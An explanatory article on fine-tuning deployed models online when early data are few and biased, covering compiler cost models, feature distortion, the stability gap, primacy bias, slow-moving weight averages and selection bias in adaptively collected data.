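# Fine-tuning a model online when the first data are few and biased: what goes wrong and how slow-moving weight copies help

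## Online fine-tuning and the problem of the first rounds

Online fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on data that arrive in rounds while the model is in use. Engineers use it when a model must work in conditions that its original training data did not cover, such as a new chip, a different camera, or a live environment instead of logged data. The first rounds are risky because they contain few examples, and the model's own outputs have often determined which examples or labels those are. Training on them can make a working model worse. One common precaution is to keep a slow copy, a second set of weights that gradually follows the trained ones.

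### The loop

Deep-learning compilers give a clean example. Such a compiler takes a neural network and searches for the fastest way to run it on a given chip. A single piece of the network may have billions of candidate programs that compute the same result at different speeds. Timing them all is impossible, so the compiler relies on a cost model, a learned model that predicts how fast a program will run. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Pruner*, describe a system of this kind for graphics processors, with a cost model trained beforehand on data from other hardware. Its loop, in general terms, runs as follows:

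1. The starting model, meaning the model before any online update, goes into use. Here it ranks the programs that a search procedure proposes.
2. Its use yields data. The compiler times the ten most promising programs on the real chip.
3. The data update the model. Gradient steps on the timings collected so far change the live model, the set of weights under training.
4. The updated model goes back into use and ranks the next candidates, which determines what the compiler times next.

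One pass through the loop is a round. Qiao and colleagues ran 200 rounds, for 2,000 timings in all. The timings are few because measuring is slow. When the group profiled an existing compiler tuning an image classifier on a small NVIDIA board, measurement took 44 minutes, search 35 and training about 5. *Moses* (2022), an earlier system for transferring a cost model from one device to another, has the same structure, with the search always querying the newest version of the model.

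Step 4 separates this from ordinary fine-tuning, where the dataset is fixed before training starts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of such loops. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that someone sees after deploying a model with weights θ. Since the data depend on the weights, each update changes both the model and the data it will receive next.

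This can happen in two ways. Sometimes the model changes the world. For example, a navigation system recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest. In other cases, the model changes only which observations are collected. A chip runs a program at the same speed whatever the cost model predicted, but the compiler learns only the speeds of the programs it timed. Both effects occur in bank lending. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a customer with a high predicted risk of default may get a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An applicant whom the bank turns away never produces a repayment record.

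Running the loop for longer does not guarantee that it will correct itself. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo and colleagues that founded this field, describes how retraining can settle at a stable point, where the weights are already the best fit to the data they produce. Retraining reaches such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the weights change. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the guarantee does not apply to them. A stable point can also be a poor solution. For example, a cost model might perfectly predict the cost of every program it selects but never select from some faster family. Retraining would leave the model unchanged, and the compiler would never find the faster programs.

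### Limited data and biased data

Early data have two defects that are easy to confuse. They are limited when there are too few examples, which makes what the model learns noisy, so a different set of ten timings would have produced different weights. They are biased when the examples do not represent the model's later use. More data of the same kind fix the shortage but not the bias.

The clearest demonstration comes from opinion polling. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose with official counts. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, yet its margins of error were too narrow to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people per wave, recruited by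 post from a near-complete list of addresses, was about 4 points off by then, and its stated margin of error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the spread of the true answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, by roughly 1/√N, and the error shrinks like 1/√n. If a biased survey doubles everyone's chance of responding without changing whom it tends to reach, the middle term falls, but ρ rises by the same factor, so the error stays the same. A random sample of only nine people would also typically miss by about 17 points, since 0.5/√9 ≈ 0.17. This agrees with the paper's estimate that the Facebook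 survey was equivalent to fewer than ten random responses in April 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

A survey estimates one number, but a model fits a whole function, so the lesson from surveys has to be applied with some care. Whether a sample is biased depends on what it is used for. If a compiler times only programs that look fast, its record is a terrible sample of all programs but may still be a decent sample of the ones it needs to rank. The harm comes from programs that the model will have to rank later but the sample leaves out, and there the loop corrects errors in only one direction. If the cost model rates a slow program as fast, the compiler times it and reveals the mistake, but if it rates a fast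 program as slow, the compiler doesn't time it and the mistake stays. Pruner adds random candidates to each round's pool, which helps somewhat, but the compiler still times only those that the cost model ranks high enough.

A round of ten timings chosen by a model that learned from other hardware is small and biased. Waiting for a hundred timings before updating would reduce the noise, but reducing the bias requires examples that the model did not choose.

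### Four settings

Four kinds of system recur in the research on this problem.

The first is the compiler's cost model, which learns from the measured speeds of programs it picked itself. *TCL* (2026), a system for moving cost models between chips, likewise treats hardware measurement as the main bottleneck.

The second is an image classifier that receives unlabelled pictures unlike its training set and adapts to them using self-labels, which are labels that the model or its slow copy produced. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) studied an easier case, in which some true labels remain, and warned that self-labels may be wrong and can keep the model from learning anything new.

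The third is a reinforcement-learning agent, a system trained on rewards, that starts from recorded experience and then has to act and learn live. Many such agents learn from targets based partly on their own estimates of future reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this can become a self-reinforcing loop that drives the estimates to infinity.

The fourth is a language model that trains on text it has generated, sometimes filtered to keep the better samples. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which such repeated training degenerates, and other work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilize it.

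These systems differ most in what reliable information they receive from outside the model. The compiler receives a correct label for every program it times, so only its selection of programs may be biased. The classifier receives its images from outside but not its labels, so the labels may be wrong. An agent observes real rewards, but only in the situations its own behaviour leads to, and its training targets are partly estimates. A language model that trains on its own unfiltered output receives no outside correction unless somebody supplies it. A remedy that works for one system may therefore do little for another.

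### What an update can gain and lose

Models are usually updated because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it must handle. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs is given photographs taken at night. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes. Moving a cost model to a new chip is largely concept shift, because the same program with the same settings runs at a different speed there. Concept shift is a particular problem for preserving old knowledge, because some of that knowledge is now false.

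A model forgets when an update makes it worse at things it could already do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces this finding to McCloskey and Cohen, who showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another overwrites the weights that solved the earlier tasks. The problem persists in language models, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes sharp losses on earlier tasks after fine-tuning on later ones. Some of the loss can be temporary. Researchers call this sharp drop and recovery the stability gap.

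Some forgetting during fine-tuning is harmless. If a compiler has moved permanently to a new chip, its model no longer has to be accurate on the old one. But the model still has to keep what it learned from the old data about programs in general, because ten timings are too few to relearn it from.

Stability is a model's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn more. *FIRE* (2026) describes a conflict between the two, in which strong stability makes a model rigid and too much plasticity makes it forget what it learned before. Poor early data make this conflict worse, because a model plastic enough to adapt within a few rounds will also learn the noise and bias of those rounds.

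A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by training a new model instead of updating an old one. The compiler in *Ansor* (2020) uses a cost model built from small decision trees and trains a new one from scratch every time, which takes little compute on so little data. This leaves no inherited weights to spoil, but it also gives up the knowledge in a trained model, which is the reason to fine-tune one.

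### Slow copies and where they came from

A slow copy is one way to get some stability without freezing the live model. The usual rule is the exponential moving average (EMA), applied after each step or each round:

new copy = β × old copy + (1 − β) × live weights

The decay β, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old copy kept at each step. At β = 0.99, one per cent of the new value comes from the live weights.

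Weight averaging has several separate origins, and people adopted it for different reasons. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) traces the oldest to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990 on iterate averaging. Training on small random samples makes the weights jitter around a good solution, and averaging them over the last stretch of training gives a point closer to that solution than the final weights. The theory covered convex problems. In 2018, stochastic weight averaging applied the practice to neural networks by taking a plain average of weights saved late in training. Neither method uses the average to guide training.

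Reinforcement learning separately adopted a second copy of the network. In 2015 the deep Q-network, a system that learned Atari games from screen images, computed its training targets from a frozen copy of itself, called a target network, and refreshed that copy periodically. Murphy describes a network that takes its targets from its own live weights as "chasing its own tail". Later versions replaced the frozen copy with an EMA whose decay is about 0.999.

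In 2017, Tarvainen and Valpola used the averaged copy to learn from image sets in which only some images are labelled. Their Mean Teacher method trains the live model to match the outputs of its slow copy. They reasoned that an average of recent models gives better targets than the latest one. On photographs of house numbers, with only 250 labelled, the error rate was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the live model supplied its own targets.

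Two years later, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used a slow copy to keep its encodings consistent. The method, MoCo, learns to recognise two altered versions of one image as a pair by comparing them with thousands of stored encodings, and those comparisons mean little if the network producing the encodings changes quickly. Training failed to converge with β = 0. Accuracy on a standard test was 55.2% with β = 0.9, 59.0% with 0.999 and 58.9% with 0.9999.

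The good results from Mean Teacher and MoCo show that slow copies steady training on moving targets, but neither method started from a working model and then trained it on a few skewed examples. Showing that a slow copy also protects a deployed model in its first rounds would take separate evidence.

### Two meanings of "momentum"

He and colleagues called their rule a momentum update, and the name has caused confusion ever since, because optimisers have a momentum of their own. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running sum of recent gradients, in which older ones count for less, and moves the live weights along it:

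velocity = μ × old velocity + gradient; live weights = old live weights − learning rate × velocity

Optimiser momentum smooths the direction of updates to a single model, and after a run of bad gradients it keeps moving the weights the wrong way for a while. Raising it does not create a slow copy. An EMA of weights averages the weights themselves, which produces a second model that somebody can deploy, use as a teacher or return to. The MoCo experiments use both, with a momentum of 0.9 in the optimiser and 0.999 for the slow copy. "Momentum 0.99" in a description of a training run could refer to either, so readers should check which one it means.

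The description of Pruner shows how easily averaging weights can be confused with averaging gradients. Qiao and colleagues write that they adjust their slow copy by a momentum update "according to the gradients of the target model", with a coefficient of 0.99, and cite MoCo as the precedent. MoCo averages weights. Their description matches MoCo's method if "gradients" means the total change that a round of training made to the live model. Each round starts the live model from the slow copy, so if training then moves the weights by Δ, the EMA rule sets the new slow copy to old copy + (1 − β) × Δ. With β = 0.99, the slow copy moves by one per cent of the change. The word "target" can also confuse readers, because Pruner's target model is the live one, fine-tuned for the target chip, while the target network in reinforcement learning is the slow copy.

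## How early updates damage a working model

The lower layers of a neural network turn an input into features, which are numbers that describe it. The output layer, or head, combines the features into a prediction. Most of what a trained model has learned about programs or images in general is in its features. Early updates can damage the features, the head, or the fit between the two. Further training repairs only some of this damage.

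### Distorted features

Damage to the features often starts with a head that does not fit the new data. Gradient descent reduces the error by changing whatever weights affect it, so it alters good features to make up for the poor fit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature distortion and explains why it hurts performance on inputs that the new data leave out.

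Suppose, for example, that the right output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The model has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1 from its original training, and a head that multiplies the feature by v. The model would be right everywhere with v = 2, but v starts at 0, and every early example has x₂ = 0. If training changes only the head, v rises to 2 and the model is correct. If training changes all the weights in small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model now fits every example it has seen, but b₂ is still 1 because x₂ was always 0, so the model predicts 1.25x₂ where the answer is 2x₂.

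Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks whose original features are nearly ideal. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves an error on inputs outside the range of the training data, and the error has a lower bound that holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The bound depends on how badly the head fits at the start, which they measure as

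φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|

where v₀ is the starting head and v\* the best one. If φ is zero, the bound gives no reason to expect harm. In the example, a head that starts at 2 makes no errors, so there are no gradients and the features stay as they were. This suggests training the head alone first, with the features frozen, and only then training everything.

The group tested this on ten image collections that differed from the training images, for example by asking a network trained on sketches to classify photographs and paintings. The average accuracies were:

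| Which layers training changed | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training all the layers beat training the head alone on only two of the ten shifted collections, and both closely resemble the training images. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using accuracy on the shifted images, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the head alone, so overfitting from training too long does not explain the gap.

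The accuracy results are strong, but the direct measurements of features support the theory less clearly. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not move features outside the range of the training data at all. On a set of animal photographs, though, it moved the features of shifted images by an average distance of 0.0167, nearly as far as those of training-like images (0.0188), so deep networks evidently change much more broadly than the linear model does. Training the head first did cut both distances to about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

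These results may not fully apply to online fine-tuning, because the networks in these experiments had new heads and at least 20,000 training images, whereas an online model normally keeps its old head and sees far fewer examples. But an old head can also fit badly if the right answers have changed. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) trained a network repeatedly on the same small photographs, shuffling which label belonged to which class each time. In principle only the last layer had to change, but ordinary training also changed the layer before it a great deal. When they blended the old objective into the new one at the start of each task, that layer changed much less and test accuracy on the new task was higher. A cost model on a new chip is in a similar position, because its head still predicts the old chip's speeds.

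Training the head first does not always protect the features a model already has. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a network that already had 20 of the 21 features it needed. The best head for those 20 features partly compensates for the missing one, so its weights are slightly wrong. Once full training begins and the network learns the last feature, the head has to readjust, and the 20 good features shift with it. In their simulation, training the head first delayed this distortion, but the features ended up about as distorted as with ordinary fine-tuning. Training the lower layers much more slowly than the head nearly prevented the distortion, as did penalising distance from the starting weights, but both methods needed many more passes over the data.

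Some image networks also have a weak point outside the head. Their batch normalisation layers rescale signals using running averages of the signals' mean and variance. When a network trains on images from a different source, those averages shift, which changes the features. Ha, Jung and Lee (2023), in *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning*, consider this one of the main causes of distortion. Many engineers therefore freeze the averages during fine-tuning, although Ha and colleagues argue that freezing makes training less effective. Since the averages depend only on the inputs, a few unrepresentative batches can shift them even if every label is correct.

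### Bias toward the classes in the early data

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Training with the standard loss raises the score of the correct class for each example and lowers the others. If the early data contain no examples of a class, training only lowers that class's score.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*. They fine-tuned classifiers that could already recognize many classes on images in a new style, such as sketches, using only about half of the classes. Then they tested the classifiers on all the classes in the new style. The table gives accuracy on the classes missing from fine-tuning. Its last column gives that accuracy after the group added the same constant to the scores of all the missing classes.

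| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After adding the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S (paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 23.8% | 3.5% | 47.6% |
| VTAB (varied recognition tasks) | 57.4% | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5% | 22.4% | 66.9% |

Average accuracy over all classes can hide this collapse. On the first benchmark, overall accuracy rose from 23.6% to 43.3% because accuracy on the classes in the fine-tuning data rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, even though the model had almost stopped recognising the other half of its classes.

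A single constant can repair much of the damage because training lowers the scores of all the missing classes by nearly the same amount, having no examples to tell them apart. Their order therefore survives. The probability that a classifier gives to a missing class is the probability that the image belongs to any missing class, multiplied by the probability that it belongs to this one if it does. Mai and colleagues found that only the first probability had deteriorated.

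Fine-tuning even improved the features. To check them without the head, the group averaged the features of held-out images in each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, accuracy on the missing classes in the ImageNet benchmarks rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after. The constant in the table is a best case, because the group chose it using the test labels. Two methods that estimated it from the fine-tuning data alone restored accuracy on the missing Office-Home classes to 44.9% and 63.1%. On the ImageNet benchmarks, the best constant also reduced accuracy on the fine-tuned classes from 81.3% to 73.6%.

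The experiments differ in two ways that could explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that fine-tuning distorts features. Mai and colleagues began with heads that already fitted their classes, which removes the main cause of distortion in the linear theory. They also tested the missing classes in the same new style as the fine-tuning images, and did not test whether the models still worked in the original style. Training on sketches of some animals may well improve the features for sketches of other animals while making them worse for photographs.

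Freezing the head to prevent output bias lowered accuracy on the missing classes in the nearest-average test on Office-Home. Accuracy was 73.7% before fine-tuning, 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% after fine-tuning with the head frozen. Mai and colleagues suspect that training lowers the missing classes' scores whether or not the head is frozen, and that with a frozen head it can do so only by changing the features.

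Their results are least reassuring for a first round of fine-tuning. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning data held few classes, or only similar ones such as breeds of dog. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as the widely used Adam, also did visible harm when the learning rate was too high. A classifier whose first day of data from a new camera contains only three classes is in a worse position than one whose data contains half of all classes. If it also produces its own labels, the missing classes will appear in its training data even less often.

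### The stability gap

Researchers used to test a continually trained model only after it had finished learning each new set of data. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every gradient step. Their classifier learned 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks of five classes each, using replay, which mixes stored older examples into the training batches. Its final accuracy, averaged over all the tasks, was 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task, averaged over those tasks, was 0.5%. The classifier had forgotten nearly all of each earlier task and then relearned part of it. The usual tests had missed this drop and recovery, which is called the stability gap.

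The drop can be brief. When De Lange and colleagues tested every 1,000 steps, the lowest average they observed was 3.6%, so they had missed the lowest point. The drop also grows with the distribution shift, much faster than the final loss of accuracy does. In one experiment, a network learned handwritten digits at three successive angles. When the researchers increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average worst accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

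De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient in two:

total gradient = α × gradient on new data + (1 − α) × gradient on old data

A model that has finished learning the old data is near a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The new data have a large gradient from the start, so the first steps follow the new data almost alone, even if replay fills half of every batch with old data. The old gradient grows large enough to pull the weights back only after performance on the old data has worsened. On this account, replay preserves old knowledge partly by making the model relearn what it has lost.

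Penalties on changing the weights have the same weakness. A penalty proportional to the squared distance from the old weights has zero gradient at those weights and a small one nearby, so it does little in the first few steps. De Lange and colleagues found the gap with two such methods, and with one that trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs. A pull toward a slow copy must be just as weak at first, because the copy and the live model are identical before the first update.

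Storing too little old data does not fully explain the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five tasks and kept every earlier example, so that in each task it trained on all the data so far. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely when a new task arrived. The training objective was as good as it could be, so the drop came from the path that gradient descent took. A better path probably exists, since the paper cites studies in which the loss on the old task stays low all along the straight line between the old weights and weights that solve all the tasks. Hess and colleagues tried to find such a path during training by removing from each gradient step the part that conflicted with the old data, but this brought no clear and consistent benefit.

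In November 2026, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven found the same pattern in agents (*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*). They used two simple balancing problems, a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum, in which the agent sees four numbers describing the current state. They made three tasks from each problem by multiplying those numbers by a different random rotation or reflection for each task and adding a task label. The physics and the rewards stayed the same. The agents learned the tasks one after another but kept practising the earlier ones, with each task given an equal share of every training batch. The researchers ran four standard algorithms with 50 random seeds each and tested the agents every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of a task.

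All four algorithms showed a sharp drop on an earlier task after at least one switch, then recovered partially or fully. The drop remained when Pusch and colleagues changed how they handled the optimiser's memory, the stored experience and the amount of exploration at each switch. They also tested the weights on the straight line between the networks from before and after each task. For both versions of soft actor-critic, performance on the first task stayed high along that line, even though it had plunged during training. For the other two algorithms, the deep Q-network and DDPG, performance dropped sharply at points along the line. Averaging good old and new weights can therefore produce a bad network. The experiments used tiny problems with abrupt, artificial changes, so they show that the gap exists in reinforcement learning but give little indication of its size in a real system.

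Much of the stability gap in image classifiers arises in the head. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) compared the ordinary head with a nearest-average classifier that used the same features and had access to all the data so far. On a set of 100 classes split into five tasks, accuracy during a new task fell by 54.0% of its previous value with the ordinary head and by 13.9% with the nearest-average classifier. Much of what looks like sudden forgetting is therefore the output bias described in the previous section, which sets in within a few steps and eases as replay raises the old classes' scores again. This bias cannot explain every case, because the rotated digits always had the same ten classes and the balancing agents always had the same actions.

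The optimiser can make the drop worse. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, a 2025 paper on networks that keep all their old data, found the clearest gaps with Adam and with optimiser momentum, because the accumulated gradients carried the weights too far at each switch. Clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients often reduced the gap, but did not remove it in the experiments by Pusch and colleagues, who cleared it at every switch.

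A gentler switch helps more directly. Patil and colleagues trained on a mixture of the old and the new loss,

(1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1. The new data then have little influence at the moment when the old data offer the least resistance. On ten classes in five tasks, this made the drop much smaller than an abrupt switch did. The method needs old data, or at least a stored estimate of the old objective, and it can last too long. In the group's experiments with shuffled labels, spreading the change over the whole of training made the model worse at the new task.

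For a model in use, the timing of the drop matters as much as its depth. A classifier in a laboratory can recover from the drop before anyone uses it. In an online loop, each round may take only a few gradient steps on a few examples before the model is used again, so training may stop near the lowest point. The compiler would then choose its next ten programs with a cost model temporarily worse than the one it started with.

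### The lasting effect of early data

Early training can also do harm that later data fail to undo. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the name "primacy bias" for a model's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages the rest of its learning.

Their first experiment was deliberately extreme. An agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 data points, and the group updated it 100,000 times on those points alone. They then continued training as normal, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

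Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the poor results came from the data, since a bad agent visits uninformative situations. Their agent performed badly because it made nine updates for every step it took, instead of the usual one. They gave all the experience it had collected to a new agent with random weights, which learned fast and came close to the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

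To remedy this, the group periodically reset the last layers of the network, or in one algorithm the whole network, to random weights and kept all the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, an agent's typical score (the average over the middle half of the runs) rose from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated robots, one algorithm's score rose from 501 to 656, and that of another, which learns from camera images, rose from 569 to 762. The uncertainty ranges overlap only for the first robot result. On tasks where the agent had no such problem, resets caused only short drops in performance. Emptying the store of experience at each reset was very harmful, and conventional protections against overfitting did not work as well as resets.

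These agents had started from random weights, so they lost little by going back to them. A pretrained model would lose everything that made it worth fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, carried the experiment over to a language model with about three billion weights, which they trained on pairs of better and worse answers to mathematics problems. One copy trained normally. The other trained 200 times on one small batch before it saw the rest of the data, and its mathematics never caught up. Their remedy is a partial reset toward the starting model:

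new weights = α × live weights + (1 − α) × starting weights

This looks like the rule for an exponential moving average, but the starting weights stay fixed.

Both priming experiments exaggerate what a careful engineer would do, but milder forms are easy to produce by accident. A compiler that trains in every round on all its timings so far uses the first ten timings in all 200 rounds and the last ten in only one. It therefore trains most on the oldest data, which were selected when the model was least adapted. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that this imbalance can also make resets ineffective. An agent that reset several times still overfitted its early experience, because each new network trained on a store in which the older data again dominated the sampling. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the sampling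 may need correcting as well as the weights.

The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image networks of different widths on randomly labelled pictures and then, for much longer, mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than identical networks trained on correct labels from the start, but the difference nearly vanished in large networks. The small networks had largely forgotten the random labels by then, so bad data can reduce a model's accuracy even after the model forgets what it learned from them. Harwani and Zheng also found that small networks reused many of the same internal units for both tasks, while large ones had room to use others.

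In language models with between 100 million and a billion weights, spending the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish raised the final error on English at every size, even though the larger models were trained on more data. Replacing some of the early updates with batches of the later English text reduced the harm. These results make it more likely that a small model, such as a compiler's cost model, is more vulnerable than a large one when early training goes on too long. They do not show that ten bad examples have a lasting effect, because the early data made up half of all training.

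The starting model can also carry a bias from its original training data. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, a November 2026 paper, studies models whose original data came mostly from a few classes. Their features represent rare classes poorly, and later reinforcement learning tends to leave rare or difficult examples unexplored.

### Telling a temporary drop from lasting harm

A temporary drop and lasting harm look alike on a chart of recent performance. The simplest way to tell them apart is to keep training a copy of the live model, one that is not in use, on the same new data mixed with old data. If performance on the old data recovers within a reasonable number of steps, the drop was a stability gap. If it does not, the experiments above suggest two further checks. The first is to add a constant to the scores of the missing classes, or to classify by the nearest class average, which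 shows whether the features are intact and only the head is biased. The second is to train a fresh copy of the starting model on all the data collected so far, the test Nikishin and colleagues used on their failing agent. If the fresh copy does clearly better than the live model, the data are usable and the live weights are the problem.

Whether the drop is temporary or lasting determines what to do next. If it is temporary, the old model can stay in service until the new one recovers, and a more gradual switch of objectives will make the drop smaller in the next round. Resetting the new model to the old weights would throw away useful learning and lead to the same drop again. If the harm is lasting, waiting makes it worse, because each round collects more data with a damaged model. The better course is to go back to earlier weights, keep the data, and train again with fewer passes over the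 first examples. A reset usually causes a temporary drop of its own. The agents of Nikishin and colleagues recovered from theirs within a few thousand steps, but nobody depended on those agents in the meantime.

Temporary drops can also cause permanent losses. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly just after a switch to new data. Replacing Adam with it substantially improved how much models retained in the end, which suggests that much of lasting forgetting begins in those first unstable steps.

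How long the weights stay bad also determines how much a slow copy can help. With a decay of 0.999 per step, bad weights make up about 5% of the copy after 50 steps and more than 99% after 5,000.

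## Judging the first data and deciding how much of the model to change

The damage described so far comes from updates that the data could not support. An engineer can avoid some of it by checking how the loop collected its first data and changing only as much of the model as those data justify.

### How selection biases the data

Suppose a compiler compares two equally fast programs. Both have a true score of 0, and each timing adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The compiler times each program once, then keeps timing only the one that scored higher. The lower score averages −1/√π, or about −0.56, and that program's estimate stays there because the compiler never times it again. The higher score averages +0.56. A second timing averages 0, so it brings that program's estimate down to +0.28 on average, and further timings bring it closer to 0.

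Each program loses half the time, so over many repetitions its estimate averages (−0.56 + 0.28)/2 = −0.14. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the same downward bias occurs under a broad class of selection rules. They assume that a better average never makes an option less likely to be measured again, and that the results of a losing option do not affect which of the others wins. Then no option's average is too high in expectation, and it is too low whenever the option's own results influence how often it is measured. A lucky start leads to more measurements, which pull the average back toward the true value, while an unlucky start leads to fewer, so the low average is corrected less.

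Running the loop for longer may not help. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with two options whose true values were 1.0 and 0.75, a rule that always picked the better-looking option had a bias of −0.29 after eight measurements and still about −0.2 after 1,000. A rule that picked at random 10% of the time had nearly as much bias at first (−0.25), but almost none in long runs. Rules that deliberately favour little-measured options still leave some bias. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) tested two of them on three options with 200 measurements, and all three averages were too low.

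Selection can make a team too pessimistic about the options it rejected, but it can also make the team too optimistic about the winner, which owes its place partly to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this second bias in loops that repeatedly revise a language-model system and keep the revisions that score well on a small set of questions. After 19 generations, the loops' own records overstated the improvement by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest question set and 1.8 points with the largest.

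Unlike a list of separate averages, a learned model also changes its predictions for similar programs when it is trained on one program's timing. This can correct the prediction for a wrongly rejected program without timing it again, but one timing that is off by chance can also distort the predictions for a family of programs.

The trap also exists when a model's uncertainty determines what to measure. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, fine-tuned models that predict the forces between atoms, starting from a single labelled structure. The labels came from a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, which the simulation ran only when the estimated chance of a large error exceeded 5%. If that estimate is too low, the calculations stop, and so do the data that would reveal the mistake. The group had no validation set, so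 they made the early uncertainty estimates deliberately large and lowered them as data came in. In one test the actual errors were about twice as large as the disagreement between the model's eight versions, so without correction the simulation would have relied on the model too much.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Importance weighting corrects for selection by giving more weight to examples that had little chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for active learning, in which a model's outputs determine which examples people label next. Suppose there is a pool of N candidates, from which the procedure labels M without repeats. If the m-th pick had probability q, its loss gets the weight

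weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Under random selection, every weight is 1. Suppose a compiler picks ten programs from a pool of 1,000. If the first pick was ten times more likely than under random selection, its weight is about 0.11. If it was ten times less likely, its weight is about 9.9, so it counts nearly as much as ten ordinary examples. The weighted average equals the model's average loss on the pool in expectation, but a few rare picks can dominate it. In short simulations by Nie and colleagues, weighting by inverse probability removed the bias but made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large as that of the plain averages. Measuring each selected option twice, once to guide the selection and once for the estimate, also removed the bias and raised the error by at most about a third, but it leaves half the measurements out of the estimate.

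Weighting works only if every candidate had some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some candidates had none, the expected estimate is too low by exactly

(1/N) × the total loss on the candidates with no chance

Suppose a compiler never times a family of programs that makes up 20% of the pool. The model's average loss is 5 on that family and 1 on the rest, so the true average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The weighted estimate averages 0.8, as if the model's loss on the untimed family were 0.

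A compiler that always times the ten top-ranked programs has no chance of timing any others, so sample weights can't correct the bias in its data. For weighting to work, the compiler has to pick programs at random some of the time. If each pick has a 10% chance of being uniformly random, no weight exceeds ten. Even then, the weights only make the sample represent the pool of programs that the search procedure proposes, so they can't correct for a family it never proposes.

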